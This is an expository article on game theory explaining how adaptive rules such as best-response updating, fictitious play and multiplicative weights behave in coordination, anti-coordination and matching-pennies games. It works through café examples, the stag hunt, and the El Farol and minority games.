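# Coordination and Anti-Coordination Games: When Players Who Match or Mismatch Each Other Settle Down

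## Games, adaptive rules and what convergence means

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. In a coordination game, people gain by making the same choice, such as driving on the same side of the road, while in an anti-coordination game they gain by making different choices, such as picking a radio channel that nobody else is using. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use both kinds of game to study how people, animals and learning programs reach stable behaviour by trial and adjustment. Simple adjustment usually settles when everyone wants to match or everyone wants to differ, but it can go on for ever when some want to match and others want to differ.

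### Two friends and two cafés

Ana and Ben each choose a café for the afternoon, the Harbour (H) or the Terrace (T), without telling the other. They like each other's company and do not care which café they share. Give a person 1 for an outcome she likes and −1 for one she dislikes, and put Ana's payoff before Ben's. The both-match game is then:

| | Ben: H | Ben: T |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: H** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
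| **Ana: T** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose they have quarrelled, and each would rather have a café without the other in it. This is the both-mismatch game:

| | Ben: H | Ben: T |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: H** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ana: T** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Or perhaps only Ben is still angry. Ana wants company, and Ben wants to avoid her:

| | Ben: H | Ben: T |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: H** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
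| **Ana: T** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This last game is called matching pennies. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ, so H and T can also stand for heads and tails. In every cell Ana gains exactly what Ben loses, so the game is zero-sum. Matching pennies has one coordinator, a player who gains by choosing the same action as others, and one anticoordinator, a player who gains by choosing a different one.

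An action profile lists one action for every player, for example (H, T) for Ana at the Harbour and Ben at the Terrace. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player gains by deviating alone, and it is pure if everyone plays a fixed action. In the both-match game the pure equilibria are (H, H) and (T, T). In the both-mismatch game they are (H, T) and (T, H). Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium because one player always gains by moving. At (H, H) Ben gains by leaving for the Terrace, at (H, T) Ana gains by following him, at (T, T) Ben gains by returning to the Harbour, and at (T, H) Ana gains by following him again. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, traces the same cycle and concludes that a learning program that can only play fixed actions cannot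 represent the solution of this game.

The solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise. Let q be the probability that Ben goes to the Harbour. As a coordinator, Ana expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from the Harbour and 1 − 2q from the Terrace. She should always choose the Harbour if q is above ½ and the Terrace if it is below ½, so she is willing to randomise only at q = ½, where the two payoffs are equal. For an anticoordinator the signs flip, but the payoffs are still equal only at q = ½. All three games therefore have an equilibrium in which both friends toss a fair coin and each expects 0. This is the only equilibrium in matching pennies, but the other two games also have two pure equilibria, which are better because they give both friends 1.

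Oddly, Ben's equilibrium probability depends on Ana's payoffs and not on his own, because it is whatever leaves her indifferent. If Ana came to value meeting at the Harbour at 3 instead of 1, her two payoffs would be 4q − 1 and 1 − 2q, and Ben's equilibrium probability of going there would drop to ⅓, even though his own payoffs had not changed. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but his theorem does not cover how they would reach one.

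### Preference graphs and potential games

A game's preference graph shows the players' incentives without the payoff numbers. It has a node for every pure profile and an arrow for every change by a single player that does not lower that player's payoff. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, show how much of game theory one can restate using these graphs.

In the both-match game, each of the two mismatched profiles has an arrow to each of the matched ones, (H, H) and (T, T). In the both-mismatch game, all four arrows are reversed. Swapping the labels Harbour and Terrace for Ben alone turns the both-mismatch game into the both-match game. No relabelling does this to matching pennies, because swapping Ben's labels only makes Ben the coordinator and Ana the anticoordinator. The four arrows in matching pennies form a loop, from (H, H) to (H, T) to (T, T) to (T, H) and back to (H,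 H).

Ignoring ties, Biggar and Shames count only four different graphs for games with two players and two actions each. Two describe games in which at least one player has an action that is better whatever the other player does. The remaining two are the graphs of the friends' games.

A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that can all reach one another along arrows and that no arrow leaves. In the both-match game, (H, H) is a sink equilibrium by itself, and so is (T, T). In matching pennies, the only sink equilibrium is the loop through all four profiles. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, because from any profile in a finite graph, some path of arrows leads to such a set.

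In a potential game, a single function of the action profile rises whenever any player improves her own payoff by changing her action. The economists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1996, along with a stricter version in which the function rises in fixed proportion to the player's gain. In the both-match and both-mismatch games, the common payoff is itself such a function. No player can gain by changing her action alone at the profile where the function is highest, so a potential game always has a pure equilibrium. Matching pennies has no such function, because the function would have to rise at every step of the game's four-step loop of improving moves and still return to its starting value. Biggar and Shames give the general rule that a potential of this kind exists exactly when the preference graph contains no cycle.

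### Four adaptive rules

An adaptive rule is a method a player uses to revise her behaviour based on what has happened. All four rules below are uncoupled, meaning that a player needs to know her own payoffs and what the others do, but not their payoffs.

One example can illustrate all the adaptive rules. Ana and Ben have played matching pennies four times, with profiles (H, H), (H, H), (H, T) and (T, H), so each has gone to the Harbour (H) in three of the four rounds. In the formulas, $u_i(a, x_{-i})$ is player $i$'s payoff from action $a$ when the others play $x_{-i}$, and $x_i(a)$ is the probability that player $i$ chooses $a$.

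**Best-response updating.** Players switch to their best response to the current profile:

$$a_i^{t+1} \in \arg\max_a \; u_i(a, a_{-i}^t)$$

The last profile was (T, H). Ana wants to be where Ben was, so she moves to the Harbour. Ben was alone, which suits him, so he stays, and the next profile is (H, H). Players may revise one at a time or all at once. The difference can matter, because players who revise together each respond to choices that the others may be changing at the same time.

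**Fictitious play.** Each player best-responds to the frequencies $\bar{x}_{-i}^t$ with which the others have played in all rounds so far:

$$a_i^{t+1} \in \arg\max_a \; u_i(a, \bar{x}_{-i}^t)$$

Brown proposed the rule in 1949, which makes it the oldest of the learning rules that game theorists still study. Against a Ben who has gone to the Harbour three times in four, Ana expects ¾ − ¼ = ½ from the Harbour and −½ from the Terrace, so she chooses the Harbour. Ben expects −½ from the Harbour and ½ from the Terrace, so he chooses the Terrace. The next profile is (H, T). Ben's memory has led him somewhere else than best-response updating did: he moves away from where Ana usually goes, not from where she went last. The frequencies of H now become ⅘ for Ana and ⅗ for Ben. In general,

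$$\bar{x}_i^{t+1} = \bar{x}_i^t + \frac{1}{t+1}\left(a_i^{t+1} - \bar{x}_i^t\right)$$

where $a_i^{t+1}$ stands for probability 1 on the chosen action. The steps shrink as the history grows. With a suitable change of clock they blend into smooth motion, which gives the continuous best-response dynamic:

$$\dot{x}_i = BR_i(x_{-i}) - x_i$$

Here $BR_i$ is the best response and the dot means the rate of change. In *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games*, Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007) describe how each player's mixture moves in a straight line toward her current best response and changes direction when that best response changes. At the point of change she is indifferent between two actions, so any mixture of them is also a best response, and the equation may allow more than one path.

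**Multiplicative weights.** In a two-player game, the best response to past frequencies is simply the action that would have earned most in total over the past rounds. Fictitious play puts all the probability on that action. Under multiplicative weights a player leans towards it instead, multiplying the weight of each action by a factor that grows with its payoff and then rescaling so that the probabilities add to one:

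$$x_i^{t+1}(a) = \frac{x_i^t(a)\, e^{\eta\, u_i(a,\, x_{-i}^t)}}{\sum_b x_i^t(b)\, e^{\eta\, u_i(b,\, x_{-i}^t)}}$$

The learning rate η sets how fast Ana shifts toward the option with the higher expected payoff. Suppose she and Ben each currently choose the Harbour (H) with probability 0.75, and η is 0.1. As just calculated, Ana's expected payoff is ½ from H and −½ from T. Her weight on H becomes 0.75 × e^0.05 ≈ 0.788 and her weight on T becomes 0.25 × e^−0.05 ≈ 0.238, so her new probability of H is about 0.768. Ben's falls to about 0.731.

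**The replicator dynamic.** Biologists wrote down this equation in 1978 for the shares of competing types in a population. It is also the limit of multiplicative weights as the learning rate goes to zero, as Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, derive within a wider family of rules:

$$\dot{x}_i(a) = x_i(a)\left[u_i(a, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\right]$$

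An action's share grows at a rate equal to its current share times its advantage over the player's average payoff. From the same start, Ana earns ½ from the Harbour and ¼ on average, so her probability of H grows at the rate 0.75 × ¼ = 0.1875. Ben's shrinks at the same rate. After 0.1 units of time, the probabilities are about 0.769 for Ana and 0.731 for Ben, almost the same as after one round of multiplicative weights with η = 0.1. Unlike under the best-response rules, an action with share zero keeps share zero, however high its payoff would be.

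### What can converge

Saying that play "converges" is ambiguous unless we specify what settles down. It could be the players' actions, which an observer would see; their current mixed strategies, called the last iterate in the literature; the time averages, meaning the frequencies of play over all rounds so far; or only the payoffs.

Suppose Ana alternates between the cafés, H, T, H, T and so on, so her action never settles. The share of rounds she has spent at the Harbour runs 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½, and after any odd number n of rounds it exceeds ½ by 1/(2n). The time average therefore converges to the probability she would use in the mixed equilibrium, although she never randomizes. The actions of a player who tosses a fair coin every day never settle either, but her last iterate is ½ from the first day. *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (2015) uses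 the terms weak and strong learning for this contrast. In strong learning, the players' period-by-period strategies reach equilibrium, not just their averages.

With two players, averages can leave out more. Here are three ways two coordinators in the both-match game can each spend half their afternoons at the Harbour.

| How they play | Profiles that occur | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate in step | (H, H) and (T, T), half the time each | 1 every round |
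| Alternate out of step | (H, T) and (T, H), half the time each | −1 every round |
| Toss separate fair coins | All four, a quarter of the time each | 0 on average |

If we look only at how often each player chooses each action, all three cases are identical and match the mixed equilibrium. But only the independent coin-tossers are playing that equilibrium. The friends who alternate out of step always get the worst possible payoff, even though their average play looks like equilibrium.

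Payoffs can mislead in the same way. If Ana tosses a fair coin in matching pennies, both players average 0, the equilibrium payoff, even if Ben goes to the Harbour every day. This is not an equilibrium, because Ana could do better by joining him there.

Rules also differ in which of these quantities they track, so "x converges" can mean different things in different papers. Under best-response updating and fictitious play, a player takes a definite action each round (ties aside), so the last iterate can settle only at a pure equilibrium, and matching pennies has none. Convergence theorems for fictitious play are mostly about time averages, and the variable in the continuous best-response dynamic corresponds to such an average. In the replicator dynamic, the variable is the current mixed strategy, and one has to compute its time average separately.

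Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prefer the last iterate because it reflects what the players actually do from day to day. They measure how far it is from equilibrium by the total gap, which is the sum over all players of the most each could gain by deviating alone. The total gap is zero at an equilibrium. In matching pennies, if both players choose the Harbour with probability 0.75, Ana earns ¼ and could earn ½, while Ben earns −¼ and could earn ½, so the total gap is ¼ + ¾ = 1.

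In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) call a process Nash-convergent if it converges to a Nash equilibrium from every starting profile. A stricter version also requires some quantity that falls at every step until the players reach equilibrium, which rules out processes that wander far away before coming back. The familiar adaptive rules meet these standards only in games with special structure. They are known to fail in some games with mixed incentives, such as Shapley's three-action game and Jordan's three-player game.

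### Regret and correlated equilibrium

Some guarantees hold in every game, but they concern regret and not equilibrium. A player's regret after N rounds is how much more she would have earned with the best single action in hindsight:

$$\text{Reg}_i(N) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left[u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\right]$$

A rule has no regret if this total, divided by N, shrinks to zero or below as N grows, whatever the others do. Multiplicative weights with a suitable learning rate has no regret because its total regret grows no faster than the square root of N. Cai and colleagues note that no rule can improve on that order against an opponent who picks payoffs to do harm. The two pairs of alternating friends have opposite regret. Over an even number of rounds, the friends who are out of step each earn −N, while either would have earned 0 by always going to the Harbour, so each has a regret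 of N. The friends in step each have a regret of −N, because always going to the same café would have earned them N less than alternating did.

Their routine is an equilibrium of another kind. Suppose a mediator draws a profile at random and privately tells each player only her own part in it. The draw is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by deviating from her part, given what it implies about the others' parts. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1974. A coin that both friends can see, sending them both to the Harbour on heads and both to the Terrace on tails, is a correlated equilibrium of the both-match game and gives each of them a payoff of 1. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which a player's part tells her nothing about the others' parts.

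In matching pennies, a mediator cannot help. Ana will obey the instruction H only if the profile (H, H) is at least as likely as (H, T), and T only if (T, T) is at least as likely as (T, H). Ben will obey T only if (H, T) is at least as likely as (T, T), and H only if (T, H) is at least as likely as (H, H). These four conditions follow the cycle in the preference graph, so all four profiles must have probability ¼. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore for both players to flip independent fair coins.

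A weaker notion, the coarse correlated equilibrium, requires only that no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing her recommendation. Garrido-Merchán shows that the two notions coincide with two players and two actions each, but can differ with three actions. In any finite game, if every player has no regret, the frequencies of the joint profiles approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This result concerns averages over the whole history, and as *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) points out, it implies nothing about the last iterate.

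## Games in which all players want to match, or all want to differ

In the both-match and both-mismatch games, the friends' common payoff is a potential function. Larger groups also have a potential function if all members are coordinators or all are anticoordinators, even when their tastes differ. This is why simple updating usually settles in such groups, though it can fail to settle when people move at the same time or react to a long history.

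### The potential argument on a network

Let each person on a network choose the Harbour, now written +1, or the Terrace, written −1. Person $i$ cares only about her neighbours, the set $N_i$ of people she has a link to. If she is a coordinator, her payoff is

$$u_i(x) = x_i\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i} x_j - d_i\Big)$$

where the number $d_i$ expresses her personal taste. She does better at the Harbour when the sum is above $d_i$. If she has $k_i$ neighbours, this happens when the share of them at the Harbour exceeds

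$$r_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d_i}{2k_i}$$

which is her threshold. An anticoordinator has the same payoff with the opposite sign, so she does better at the Harbour when the share there is below her threshold. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2020), in *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents*, use these payoffs for groups in which everyone observes everyone else. Their potential function carries over to networks if one counts only the pairs who have a link:

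$$\Phi(x) = \sum_{\text{links } ij} x_i x_j - \sum_i d_i x_i$$

When one coordinator $i$ switches cafés, the only terms of Φ that change are those containing $x_i$, and these terms sum to her payoff. Φ therefore rises by exactly what she gains. In a network of anticoordinators, −Φ rises by what the person switching gains. If people move one at a time and only to gain, the potential rises with every move, so no profile can occur twice. With $n$ people there are only $2^n$ profiles, so the moves must stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

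Ana, Ben and Cleo are anticoordinators, all linked to each other. Ana likes the Harbour enough to share it with one friend but not two ($d = 1$, a threshold of ¾). Ben and Cleo will each go there only if neither friend does ($d = -1$, a threshold of ¼). All three start at the Harbour.

| Step | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Mover's gain | Potential (−Φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | H | H | H | | −4 |
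| Ben leaves | H | T | H | 6 | 2 |
| Cleo leaves | H | T | T | 2 | 4 |

Nobody wants to move after that. Ben and Cleo would each rather be alone, but they prefer sharing the Terrace with each other to sharing the Harbour with Ana.

The proof relies on links being mutual, since each link appears once in Φ and must count for both of the people it joins. Suppose instead that Ana cares only about Ben, Ben only about Cleo and Cleo only about Ana, and that each wants to be at a different café from the person they care about. With only two cafés, three people in a ring cannot all differ from the next person, so somebody always wants to move. This is Jordan's three-player game with some of the labels swapped.

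*Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021) confirms that, when links are mutual, the game still has a potential even if players have personal thresholds. In *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016) proved that a network made up only of coordinators, or only of anticoordinators, almost surely reaches an equilibrium, whatever its shape and thresholds. This holds whether people update one at a time or some of their updates coincide. They found the anticoordination result more surprising, and concluded that when networks do cycle, the cause must be something else, such as imitation or a mixture of the two kinds of people. Vanelli and colleagues show that the potential disappears as soon as one coordinator interacts with one anticoordinator.

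The number of moves is also fairly small. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems*, define a whole-number potential for anticoordinators that lies between 0 and three times the number of links. It drops by at least 1 whenever somebody changes her action, so a network of 100 people with 500 links allows at most 1,500 changes, even though it has about $10^{30}$ profiles. Hoefer and Suri (2011), in *Dynamics in Network Interaction Games*, prove a looser polynomial bound for every symmetric two-action game in which all linked pairs play the same game. If payoffs differ from link to link, because some friendships matter more than others, a potential still exists and the moves still end. But in some of these networks, there are starting profiles from which every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long.

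### Moving at the same time

Suppose that Ana is at the Harbour and Ben at the Terrace in the both-match game. If only one of them revises, they meet. If both always revise at once, they swap cafés forever, each earning −1 every time. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) contains a general theorem: whenever a game has two or more pure equilibria and best responses are unique, some schedule of moves lets best-response play oscillate indefinitely. This is consistent with the result of Ramazi and colleagues, which holds with probability one and so allows such schedules as long as their total probability is zero.

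Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, proved that when all coordinators in a larger network best-respond at once, play ends either at an equilibrium or in a two-round cycle, where each person either keeps one action or changes it every round. It gets there within a number of rounds proportional to the square of the number of people.

Their proof uses a doubled network to show why no cycle is longer than two days. Every person gets a twin and is linked to her neighbours' twins instead of to the neighbours themselves. The originals start with today's profile and the twins with tomorrow's. When the originals all update together, they react only to the twins, whose choices stay fixed, so the result is the same as if the originals had updated one by one. Each such update raises the potential of the doubled network or leaves everyone in place. The twins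 then update in the same way, and the two sides keep alternating. Eventually neither side changes, and from then on each day's profile is the same as the one two days earlier. Consecutive profiles may still differ, in which case the original network switches back and forth between two profiles.

Two mismatched friends can stop swapping in step if each sometimes stays put. If each moves with probability $p$, they match in the next round with probability $2p(1-p)$. This takes two rounds on average at $p = ½$, and between five and six at $p = 0.9$. Hoefer and Suri call this hesitation inertia. Under their protocol, people switch with a probability proportional to their relative gain, and after some rescaling of the payoffs the expected time to equilibrium is polynomial. For coordinators this can be much faster than taking turns. For anticoordinators a single fixed probability sometimes works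 better, but one that is slightly too high can make the whole network oscillate.

### The miscoordination trap

Players can fall into the same swapping under fictitious play, even though each player looks at the whole history and not just the last move. In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) set out the rule with initial weights. Each player begins with a weight on each of the other's actions, as though she had already seen some play, and adds 1 to an action's weight each time the other player takes it.

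Suppose Ana and Ben each earn 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. Their best responses are the same as in the both-match game, but each now has an expected payoff of ½ at the mixed equilibrium. Ana starts with weights of 0.7 on Ben going to the Harbour and 0.3 on the Terrace, while Ben starts with weights of 0.3 on Ana going to the Harbour and 0.7 on the Terrace.

| Round | Ana's weights on Ben (H, T) | Ben's weights on Ana (H, T) | Profile | Payoff to each |
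|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | (H, T) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7, 1.3 | 1.3, 0.7 | (T, H) | 0 |
| 3 | 1.7, 1.3 | 1.3, 1.7 | (H, T) | 0 |
| 4 | 1.7, 2.3 | 2.3, 1.7 | (T, H) | 0 |

The pattern repeats forever, and no tie ever arises that chance could break in their favour. Ana's estimate of the probability that Ben goes to the Harbour runs 0.70, 0.35, 0.57, 0.43, 0.54 and approaches ½. The averages therefore converge to the mixed equilibrium, but the players earn 0 instead of the ½ they would expect in that equilibrium.

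Fudenberg and Kreps object that in examples like this an observer would see a strong correlation between two people who are supposed to choose independently. They therefore ask for strong learning, in which current strategies converge, not just their averages.

Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, proved that two players using fictitious play almost surely end up coordinating in almost every two-action coordination game, so the trap is rare. In the trap, Ana is at the Harbour exactly when Ben is not, so their frequencies of going there add up to 1. Their beliefs must also approach the mixed equilibrium, as they do in every game of this type. This is possible only if the two equilibrium probabilities of going to the Harbour also add up to 1, and for most payoffs they don't. If Ana values a meeting at the Harbour at 2 and everything else stays the same, the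 probabilities are ½ for her and ⅓ for Ben, which don't add up to 1. From the same initial weights, Ana now stays at the Harbour in the second round and Ben joins her there. They then keep meeting, because each meeting strengthens the beliefs that led to it.

Sela and Herreiner also remark that players in the exceptional games must still coordinate if their beliefs and payoffs are rational numbers. The table above is a counterexample, since 0.7 and 0.3 are rational.

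A shorter memory makes the trap more common. Suppose both friends remember only the last three rounds. Ana values meeting at the Harbour three times as much as at the Terrace, and Ben has the opposite preference. Ana goes to the Terrace only after seeing Ben there three times in a row, and Ben goes to the Harbour only after seeing Ana there three times in a row. They switch in the same round, miss each other, and switch back. The cycle repeats every four rounds, and the friends never meet. Small changes to the payoffs do not break it, and Sela and Herreiner construct such cycles for every finite memory length. But if one player has a finite memory and the other remembers everything, they almost surely coordinate.

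Randomness also helps players avoid the mixed equilibrium. In smooth fictitious play, players choose better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best one. Kang simulated this 1,000 times on the 1-or-0 coordination game in *A Review of Smooth Fictitious Play and Fictitious Play in Repeated Games*, and no run ended at the mixed equilibrium.

### Wanting to match is not always enough

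With two actions, the averages of fictitious play at least converge. With more actions they may not, even if both players prefer every matched profile to any deviation from it. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) illustrates this with two groups of academics who periodically announce a position. They choose among three doctrines, A, B and C, each with two versions, and both groups want to choose the same version of the same doctrine. In a "squabble" they choose the same doctrine but different versions.

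Once a squabble over A begins, each group keeps switching to the version that the other has just held. Over two rounds of this, a version of A would have earned a group 24 + 6 = 30 in total, while a version of B would have earned 18 + 18 = 36. B therefore gains 6 points on A every two rounds and eventually overtakes it for both groups, who then start a squabble over B. B gives way to C in the same manner, and C to A. Each squabble has to last long enough to wipe out the lead that the current doctrine built up earlier, so the squabbles get longer. If $t_k$ is the length of squabble $k$, then

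$$t_{k+2} = 6t_{k+1} - 5t_k$$

The first squabble lasts 2 rounds, the next 14, then 74, then 374, each about five times as long as the one before. By the end of any later squabble, the current doctrine accounts for about four-fifths of all rounds so far. The next doctrine then takes over, so the averages keep swinging forever and never come near an equilibrium.

This game is fragile, because a single mistake that lets the groups agree ends their disagreement for good, and slightly different payoffs would break the construction. Foster and Young therefore add a second, more robust game. Rick and Cathy are in love but may not talk, and each day they separately choose a horse on a merry-go-round. Each gets a payoff of 6 if they sit side by side. Otherwise, their payoffs depend on who can see whom without turning round. If the number of positions is odd and at least seven, then after some histories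 fictitious play makes them chase each other round the circle forever, with longer and longer pauses between moves.

Neither game is a potential game, although both reward matching. Rick and Cathy agree that meeting is best but disagree about which way of missing each other is better, and this disagreement keeps them chasing each other. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (1998), the published version, also shows that players coordinate with probability one in the long run if they eventually forget old rounds and occasionally make small random errors. Forgetting alone is not enough, as the example of the friends with three-round memories shows.

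### Convergence that takes too long

Monderer and Shapley also proved that the averages of fictitious play do converge to equilibrium in every potential game. Their theorem gives no useful bound on the time. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, showed how bad it can be, using games in which both players always receive the same payoff. Here is their six-action example, in which one player picks the row and the other the column:

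| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs 1 to 11 form a spiral from the bottom left corner to the centre, where 11 is the only equilibrium. Players who start at 1 and take turns best-responding reach 11 in ten moves. Under fictitious play, they follow the same spiral but wait at every step. Moving from 3 to 4 gains the row player only 1 per round, while her current row has a higher total payoff against the column player's past choices, so she stays until the gains make up the difference. Each wait increases the difference that the next move must make up. If players stay put when tied, they spend 7 rounds at payoff 3, 28 at payoff 4, 141 at payoff 5 and 846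 at payoff 6. They first reach 11 in round 4,745,360.

For $n$ actions, Panageas and colleagues prove that the time grows at least as fast as $4^n\left((n/2-2)!\right)^4$, which is faster than exponential. Their result holds however players break ties, so it is stronger than the comparable result then available for zero-sum games, which assumed that ties were broken in the least helpful way.

*(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* adapts the spiral to a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. It proves that these rules can also need exponentially many rounds in a two-player potential game, even though the potential never falls if the learning rate is small enough. With many players and only two actions each, fictitious play can be slower still, taking time doubly exponential in the number of players. These rules are slow because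 they depend on accumulated history. Gradient descent, which adjusts the current strategy in the direction of current payoffs, reaches an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. The slow examples are worst cases built for the proofs, and they do not show that ordinary coordination problems are slow.

### Which equilibrium a population reaches

A potential argument shows that play stops somewhere, but a coordination game usually has several places to stop. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag, which takes two people to catch, and hare. Bokrantz, in a student essay on conventions, uses these payoffs:

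| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. But if a hunter thinks that the other will hunt stag with probability $p$, she expects $4p$ from stag and $3p + 2(1-p) = p + 2$ from hare, so stag is better only if $p$ is above ⅔. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, does better with hare. Game theorists therefore call hare risk dominant.

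Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied how a large population learns to play such a game. In each period, randomly chosen players look at a sample of what others did recently and best-respond to it. If players make no errors, the population almost surely settles on one pure equilibrium and repeats it forever, which makes it a convention. Mailath (1998) likewise describes conventions as symmetric equilibria of coordination games that a population has learned to play. In the hunting game, either convention could emerge, depending on chance events early on.

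Young then lets players make a mistake with a small probability ε, so the population occasionally switches from one convention to the other. Suppose that each hunter samples ten past choices. When everyone hunts stag, four mistaken hare hunters in the sample are enough to make hare the best response, because the share of stag is then 0.6. When everyone hunts hare, it takes seven mistaken stag hunters to make stag the best response. The chance of leaving the stag convention is therefore of the order of ε⁴, and that of leaving the hare convention ε⁷. If people err one time in a hundred, the population is about a million times as likely to leave the stag convention as the hare convention. As ε shrinks to zero, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare, although everyone would be better off hunting stag. Young calls a convention stochastically stable if the population still spends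 a positive share of its time there as ε shrinks to zero. *The Evolution of Conventions* finds that in two-action games the stochastically stable conventions are essentially the risk-dominant ones, but that with more actions the two can differ.

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob reached the same answer for two-action games in the same issue of *Econometrica*. In their model, people react to the current behaviour of the whole population instead of a sample of past behaviour.

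The potential function also leads to this result. Hoefer and Suri explain that in any symmetric two-action game, a pair's potential is what each player would lose by deviating alone if they match, and 0 if they do not. In the stag hunt, the potential is 4 − 3 = 1 at (Stag, Stag) and 2 − 0 = 2 at (Hare, Hare). When the noise is small, the logit rule, another noisy form of best response, spends most of its time at the profile with the highest potential, which is again the one where everybody hunts hare.

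One assumption behind this prediction is that mistakes are about equally likely in both conventions. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that without this restriction almost any convention can win. If stag hunters erred with probability ε² and hare hunters with probability ε, the chance of leaving the stag convention would be of order ε⁸ and the chance of leaving the hare convention of order ε⁷, so stag would prevail. In this game, though, it seems more likely that hare hunters err less often, because a mistake lowers a player's payoff by 2 among hare hunters and by only 1 among stag hunters, and people may be more careful when more is at stake.

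The selection argument also depends on the population reaching its long-run state soon enough to matter. With sample sizes of ten and one error in a hundred, a population could stay at the "wrong" convention for an extremely long time. Hoefer and Suri cite work by Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi on noisy coordinators, in which the time needed to reach the highest potential grows from polynomial to exponential as the network becomes better connected. The selection argument is therefore most convincing for people who interact mainly with a few neighbours.

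### When everyone wants the minority side

Anticoordinators in a large group easily reach an equilibrium if they take turns, but if they move at the same time, they have little to guide them because there are so many equilibria.

Suppose 101 people each want to be at the less crowded of the two cafés, and 60 start at the Harbour and 41 at the Terrace. If they move one at a time, people leave the Harbour until the split is 51 to 50, when nobody gains by moving. If they all respond at once, the 60 leave while the 41 stay, so all 101 meet at the Terrace. They then all switch to the Harbour, back to the Terrace, and so on, which is a two-round flip. Qiu and colleagues prove that anticoordinators who move simultaneously on any network reach either an equilibrium or a two-round flip within a number of rounds proportional to the number of links.

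The economist W. Brian Arthur described the best-known version in 1994. Each week, a hundred people independently decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them go. Any set of exactly 59 patrons is an equilibrium, and there are more than $10^{28}$ such sets. No shared forecast can be right, because everyone would go if they all expected a quiet night and stay home if they all expected a crowd. Arthur gave each simulated person several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and had each person use whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Average attendance settled at about 60, although it kept fluctuating from week to week. At any time, about 40% of the forecasts in use were above 60 and about 60% were below.

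In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang adapted the El Farol bar problem into the minority game. An odd number $N$ of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few fixed strategies, drawn at random, that prescribe a side for every possible sequence of the last $M$ winning sides. The player uses whichever strategy would have done best so far. For comparison, if 101 players chose by tossing coins, the number on one side would have a standard deviation of about 5, and about 46 or 47 players would win on average, out of a possible 50.

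Later simulations and theory showed that the players' performance depends on the ratio of $2^M$, the number of histories they can tell apart, to $N$. With two strategies each, they do best when the ratio is about a third, which for 101 players means remembering five rounds. The swings are then clearly smaller than if the players tossed coins. With much longer memories, their choices become hard to distinguish from coin-tossing. With very short memories, the swings are larger than with coins because there are few substantially different strategies, so many players hold similar ones and rush to the same side together, much like the 101 people at the cafés.

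When people on a network want to differ only from their neighbours, an equilibrium is easy to compute. Qiu and colleagues let people update in turn until they stop, which takes a number of elementary steps at most proportional to the square of the number of links. If people also count themselves, they may never stop. For example, suppose a lone driver takes the left lane whenever at least one car, including her own, is in the right lane, and otherwise takes the right lane. She then changes lane at every step. The potential does not capture this effect, because a player's link with herself contributes $x_i x_i = 1$ whatever she does.

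For such players, Qiu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a resting profile exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work on all networks. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks so that each way of making a formula true corresponds to exactly one resting profile. Efficient methods exist for some special cases, such as networks without cycles of even length. Letting players update in turn does not solve the problem in general, because the updates can run through cycles whose length is exponential in the number of players.

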